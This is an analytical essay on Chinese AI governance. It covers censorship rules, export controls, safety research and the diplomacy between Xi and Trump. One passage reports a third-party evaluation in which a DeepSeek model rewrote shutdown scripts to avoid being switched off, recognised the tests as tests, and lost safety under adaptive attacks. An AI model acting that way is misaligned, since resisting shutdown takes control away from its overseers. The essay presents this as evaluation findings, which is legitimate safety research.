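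"Loss of control" (失控) is closer to that last meaning. Xi had used the phrase in January 2026 about future technologies in general, and Arcesati believes the Shanghai speech was his first known use of it about AI specifically. She thinks it was probably a warning about AI systems that misbehave. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may show concern about flaws in the models' own design.

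Arcesati is still not convinced that Chinese leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. She thinks an essay published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech suggests a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power. She says the Western debate puts more weight on the risk that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence.

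The requirement that AI remain under human control leaves open which humans would control it. An AGI that obeyed the Politburo Standing Committee in every detail would be under human control, and so would one that obeyed an American president or the head of a company. A small group could therefore use obedient AI to rule everyone else without violating the requirement.

The strength of China's answer therefore depends on which danger is greater. If the main danger is that people lose control of AGI, human control is the right test, and how carefully a country builds AGI matters more than how the country is governed. If the main danger is that a few people use AGI to take power, the test is much too weak, because an AGI under their control would pass it. The American argument has the opposite weakness, since it focuses on who should hold power and gives much less attention to whether anyone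 will be able to control AGI.

### Equal states, unequal citizens

Equal rights between states do not protect people from their own government. Even if China had the same right to AGI as every other country, its citizens could still have no say in how the Communist Party used it.

China's closest official reply is the principle of non-interference, which holds that a country's political system is its own affair. The principle works reasonably well for a technology whose effects stay within one country, but badly for AGI if AGI brings the kind of military advantage that Amodei wanted for democracies.

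A better reply, although Chinese officials have not put it this way, is that democratic checks mostly protect a country's own voters. Kenyans and Indonesians can't vote out an American president who misuses AGI. For them, an American monopoly on AGI would also be unchecked power, and they may prefer that two rival countries have it. Beijing appeals to this worry when it complains about a few countries monopolising AI. Still, a second AGI power would not make people inside China freer, and it would add another developer whose system might escape control.

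### Censorship as safety

Chinese rules treat political content as a safety matter. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2025. Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. The standards list 31 main risks. Some match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity and social stability", come first.

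One body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions, in which advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as damage to national unity. A company can't legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the regulator and met the standards. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. Colville warns against reading too much into the pledge, which had encouraged some Western researchers to think the two countries' ideas of safety were converging.

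He also asked Chinese chatbots a few questions. When he asked in English about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes, alongside government-sponsored ones. This was a very small test, and the standards are stronger evidence because they apply to every company.

The pattern continued in 2026. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to evaluate Xi and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. The model avoided both questions and suggested changing the subject, but it gave a direct, detailed evaluation of Donald Trump.

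Models from other countries also have this problem. HRIC cites a July 2026 study of ten leading models from China and elsewhere by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. When users asked for political criticism, the models turned down 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech, but only 14 percent of those about freer countries. HRIC's explanation is that a model can absorb the limits of the information it learns from, even when no government orders it to. This is probably easier to fix than a legal duty to censor.

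Censorship matters for AGI because the methods developers use to keep a chatbot from criticising Xi could also make a far more capable system loyal to the party, or to whoever else is in charge.

Beijing can partly defend its content rules by citing the Initiative's principle that governments should respect each other's laws. That principle covers rules within China, but it doesn't justify Chinese models carrying the censorship abroad, which is the problem Basu raised. Open weights reduce this problem because skilled users can retrain a model they have downloaded, but most people will use it unmodified.

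### Taiwan's language model

Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not undermine "the diversity of world civilizations". The same month, the Cyberspace Administration issued an initiative on AI agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, uses Taiwan to test these promises.

Taiwan is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese models and data. The model uses Taiwanese government data, the languages of the island's ethnic minorities, and traditional Chinese characters rather than the simplified ones mainland China uses. By the ordinary meaning of Xi's words, this is a good example of a society using AI to protect its own culture, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it.

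Beijing does not seem to have commented on the model, but it would probably reply that Taiwan is part of China, so a promise to respect other nations would not apply. That reply would be consistent, but it would also show how narrow the principle is. The equal right to develop AI belongs to states, and Beijing claims a say in what counts as a state. Nor does that right benefit Uyghurs and Tibetans, who have no state of their own.

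### Power in American companies

The democratic AI argument has a similar gap. A private company will probably build America's AGI, and voters don't elect its executives. OpenAI's board, which was supposed to be the main check on Altman, dismissed him in November 2023 but had to take him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Amodei has accepted part of this criticism. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed AI companies among those that might use powerful AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. China makes a similar complaint when it objects to technological monopolies, though its objection is mainly that they shut other countries out.

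CNAS would answer that American companies build their technology "under the rule of law". This is a real difference, because a court can order an American company to hand over documents, Congress can regulate it, and a newspaper can investigate it without the government's permission. Chinese companies face a powerful regulator too, but that regulator answers to the party. The American advantage depends on Congress and the courts keeping real power over these companies once one of them has AGI, and they would have to establish most of that power beforehand.

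## Does China's conduct match its words?

Some observers believe China's statements reflect a real fear of dangerous AI and a sincere offer to coordinate with its rivals. Others believe Beijing is using the same statements to loosen American export controls and win over developing countries while it competes as hard as it can.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the evidence that China is sincere. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo lists statements by Xi, Ding, Li and Zhang, which MIRI reads as evidence that China has been consistently willing to engage since at least 2017. About a third of the entries come from scientists and scholars who do not speak for the government. The memo also lists only statements, so it can't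 show whether China acts on them.

The strategic reading draws on several sources. CNAS says the Communist Party seeks an advantage at every stage of the AI supply chain, including by training models on the outputs of better American ones and by obtaining banned chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open-weight releases as a hedge against American chip limits and a way to spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. It is an inference that the diplomacy is meant to loosen export controls, but an easy one, because Xi and Xie both asked for looser controls.

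Both readings could be true. Chan (2026) points out in *How China became climate-pilled* that China built its clean-energy industry both because it worried about imported oil and gas and because its policymakers came to believe that climate change was real and serious. Beijing may also be undecided. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion without making up their minds about it.

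The best evidence of whether China's government is sincere is how it acts when safety or openness requires giving up something it wants. A calculating government would act differently from a sincere one in those cases, even though both would give much the same speeches.

### Ambition at home

Chinese planners described AI as a contest years before Chinese diplomats began warning against one. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called AI a "new focus of international competition" (国际竞争的新焦点) and set out to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) for China. It aimed for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall by 2030 and for China to become what English translations often call "the world's primary AI innovation center" (世界主要人工智能创新中心), though 主要 can also mean "major", which would leave room for other centres. MIRI cites this plan as its earliest sign of Chinese willingness to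 cooperate. The plan does call for international cooperation, but seeking a first-mover advantage means racing other countries.

In April 2023, six months before the Initiative, the Politburo told officials to "attach importance to the development of AGI" (重视通用人工智能发展), foster innovation and guard against risks. It set no date or target. By AGI it may have meant general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, which had been released five months earlier, although the instruction reads like a decision to pursue human-level AI.

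Xi was more openly competitive at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He said China must "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance" (牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权), admitted that it lagged in basic theory and core technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and software. Holding the initiative means acting on one's own terms, which doesn't require being first. At the same session he said AI could be an international public good and that China should help the Global South. So he told the party much the same thing that Li told foreigners three months later. This is slight evidence that the message is sincere, although Xi's officials knew that foreigners would read the published summary.

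In its October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), the party called on China to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). The verb 抢占 means to grab something before others can. According to CNAS, the draft plan of March 2026 listed AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion.

China's government most wants to put AI to use in industry. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 targets more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The government has no comparable target for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the constraints on Chinese companies, which are racing to make other kinds of progress.

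But some of those companies do want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the same of his company. China's state policy is mainly about getting AI widely used, including in every factory. To do that, the government will support the companies that build the best models, so the policy also helps developers who are trying to reach AGI.

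The planning documents give the strategic reading only moderate support. Chinese diplomats object to blockades and disorderly competition but accept competition itself, so a plan to lead the world in AI does not contradict what they say. Such a plan is much harder to reconcile with the idea that Beijing wants everyone to slow down.

### Safety research and safety practice

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese safety work comes from Concordia AI, which publishes the State of AI Safety in China reports. The reports draw on Chinese regulations, standards, research papers and company statements. Concordia also advises AI developers and tests their models for a fee, which gives it unusual access but also a reason to stay on good terms with the people it writes about.

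The first edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in October 2023, described binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, but found few measures by companies against the most extreme risks. The May 2024 edition counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models) over the previous six months, and credited 11 research groups with a large share of them. It also noted that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued a joint statement with France and pursued talks with Washington.

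After the 2025 edition, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote in *Time* that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of that year than in the previous three years combined. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July, three days before Xi's Shanghai speech. Concordia AI's monthly count of papers rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

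The research has grown, but this is weak evidence of what companies do, because most of the research groups are at universities. Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown, and a count of papers does not measure their quality.

Company practice looks much weaker. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Many of the 857 are presumably old or minor releases, and the developers may have tested more models privately, but outsiders cannot check unpublished tests.

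DeepSeek has now gone further than most developers by paying for an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings, some of which are unflattering. In 40 percent of the relevant cases tested without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced this to 12 percent. When attackers adapted their methods to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

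Concordia AI warned that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests, which makes the 40 percent figure hard to interpret. It also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the strongest open and closed models, but cautioned that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy. The assessment came out on 26 November. If "0813" in the model's name refers to 13 August, people had been using it for three months by then.

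Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that other companies also took steps in the autumn of 2026: ByteDance set up a safety department, GLM-5.3 had a staged release, and Kimi curbed its model's use for cyberattacks. Each step burdens the company somewhat, so it is better evidence than a signature on a pledge.

### How high a priority?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave AGI-related loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it thought the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher because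 they are already likely, though less damaging.

CAICT did recommend monitoring loss of control and preparing for it. But its method is a poor fit for an irreversible disaster, because it may be too late to prepare by the time one looks likely. The report is also a year old, and in September 2026 China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI.

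CAICT was more worried about computer security. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

China may give rogue AI a low priority partly because it is confident that the state could contain it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. The Chinese government could do this more easily than most, but it could not switch off a Chinese model that people had already downloaded in other countries.

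China's main guidance on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Version 2.0, from September 2025, included a warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The remedy was thin, as a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary noted. TC260 advised developers to do more to assess how security flaws spread from one model to another. It issued version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump. Three versions in two years suggest steady official attention, but companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

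China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported. Its leaders include Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and the AI ethicist Yi Zeng, who have all warned publicly about superhuman AI. The association is a network of existing bodies, and its main job has been to represent China in discussions abroad rather than to test Chinese models before release.

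Chinese experts have proposed much stronger measures. One group, convened under the World Internet Conference, wanted international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have legal power to halt dangerous AI development. The government has adopted neither proposal. Concordia AI observed that the conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI.

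China's AI safety work is the best evidence that its stated concern about safety is sincere, and that evidence is fairly strong. Officials, scientists and some companies have put years of effort into the work, much of which is technical and of little use as propaganda. But it does not show that Beijing would give up capability for the sake of safety, because no official rule yet requires a developer to stop.

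### Open models and closed technology

China's record on openness is in some ways better than America's. Its leading developers let anyone download many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. A university in Nairobi can adapt a Chinese model without asking Beijing's permission, which is close to what the Initiative called for.

Releasing open models has also suited Chinese companies. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that developers short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next models. Releasing a model that users can run on their own machines eases that problem and brings the developer attention, investment and perhaps cloud business. The releases help other countries, but because they also benefit Chinese companies, they are weak evidence of whether China would stay open if it had more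 to lose.

In July, around the time Xi offered in Shanghai to share AI, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of new export controls that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Exporters would need permission to transfer certain designs for stacked AI chips. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing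 seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' online use of a model through its developer's interface.

In the Initiative, China opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. The draft does not clearly breach that clause. It sets up no group, and the commerce ministry says it targets no particular country. Its outright bans are also narrow, and almost any government would refuse to export an AI agent built for its own military.

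The restrictions on chip design are harder to defend. They unilaterally restrict, on national security grounds, something other countries need to build their own AI. China calls this "overstretching national security" when the United States does it. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan and others all manage technology exports. That is true, but the United States uses the same argument to defend its own controls.

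American controls go further, because they single out China and were designed to hold it back. But if national security excuses Beijing's restrictions, the Initiative needs to explain why it does not excuse Washington's. China had already imposed a broader measure in October 2025, requiring case-by-case approval for exports of rare earths used in advanced chips or in AI research with military potential. It suspended those rules a month later as part of a trade truce.

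Analysts disagree about whether China's AI models will stay open. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that the most powerful ones will not remain freely downloadable. Concordia AI concluded on 29 October that the draft would not end open weights. The exemption for public technology supports Concordia AI's view, at least for models already released. The ministries were still collecting comments in October and could change the draft.

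If China closed its best models because it was worried about bioweapons, it would hold back dangerous models at home as well as abroad, whereas if it was worried about its lead, it would restrict only foreigners. The October draft restricts exports, and the Chinese analysts who defended it spoke mostly of protecting core technology, though one also mentioned preventing proliferation. The evidence on openness therefore leans towards the strategic reading, and will do so much more strongly if the final rules stop companies from releasing new models.

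### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi called for preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. After the summit, Trump said he still meant to outpace China.

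The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report mentions no agreement on AI, only one to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

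The Americans described a more ambitious agreement. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Until one does, it is safest to treat it as Bessent's description, not a Chinese commitment.

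Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, called China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety "low". Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no way to verify compliance, and little has followed it.

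The talks are a weaker test of China than they appear, because Trump did not ask for restraint, so Xi never had to refuse it. Anthropic's Amodei provided a better test in September, when he proposed a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Beijing had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei has also argued for denying China chips. But a government that saw racing as the main danger could have welcomed the proposal and asked for better terms. The ministry's response is strong evidence against the more hopeful reading in the memo MIRI had compiled two months earlier.

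The incident channel is modest evidence to the contrary. It gets Beijing neither chips nor support from developing countries, so its most likely purpose is to prevent accidents. Its value will depend on who uses it. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told Axios (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026) that in the Biden-era talks China often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI and used the meetings mainly to learn about the United States. She would take the new dialogue seriously if China sent technical experts.
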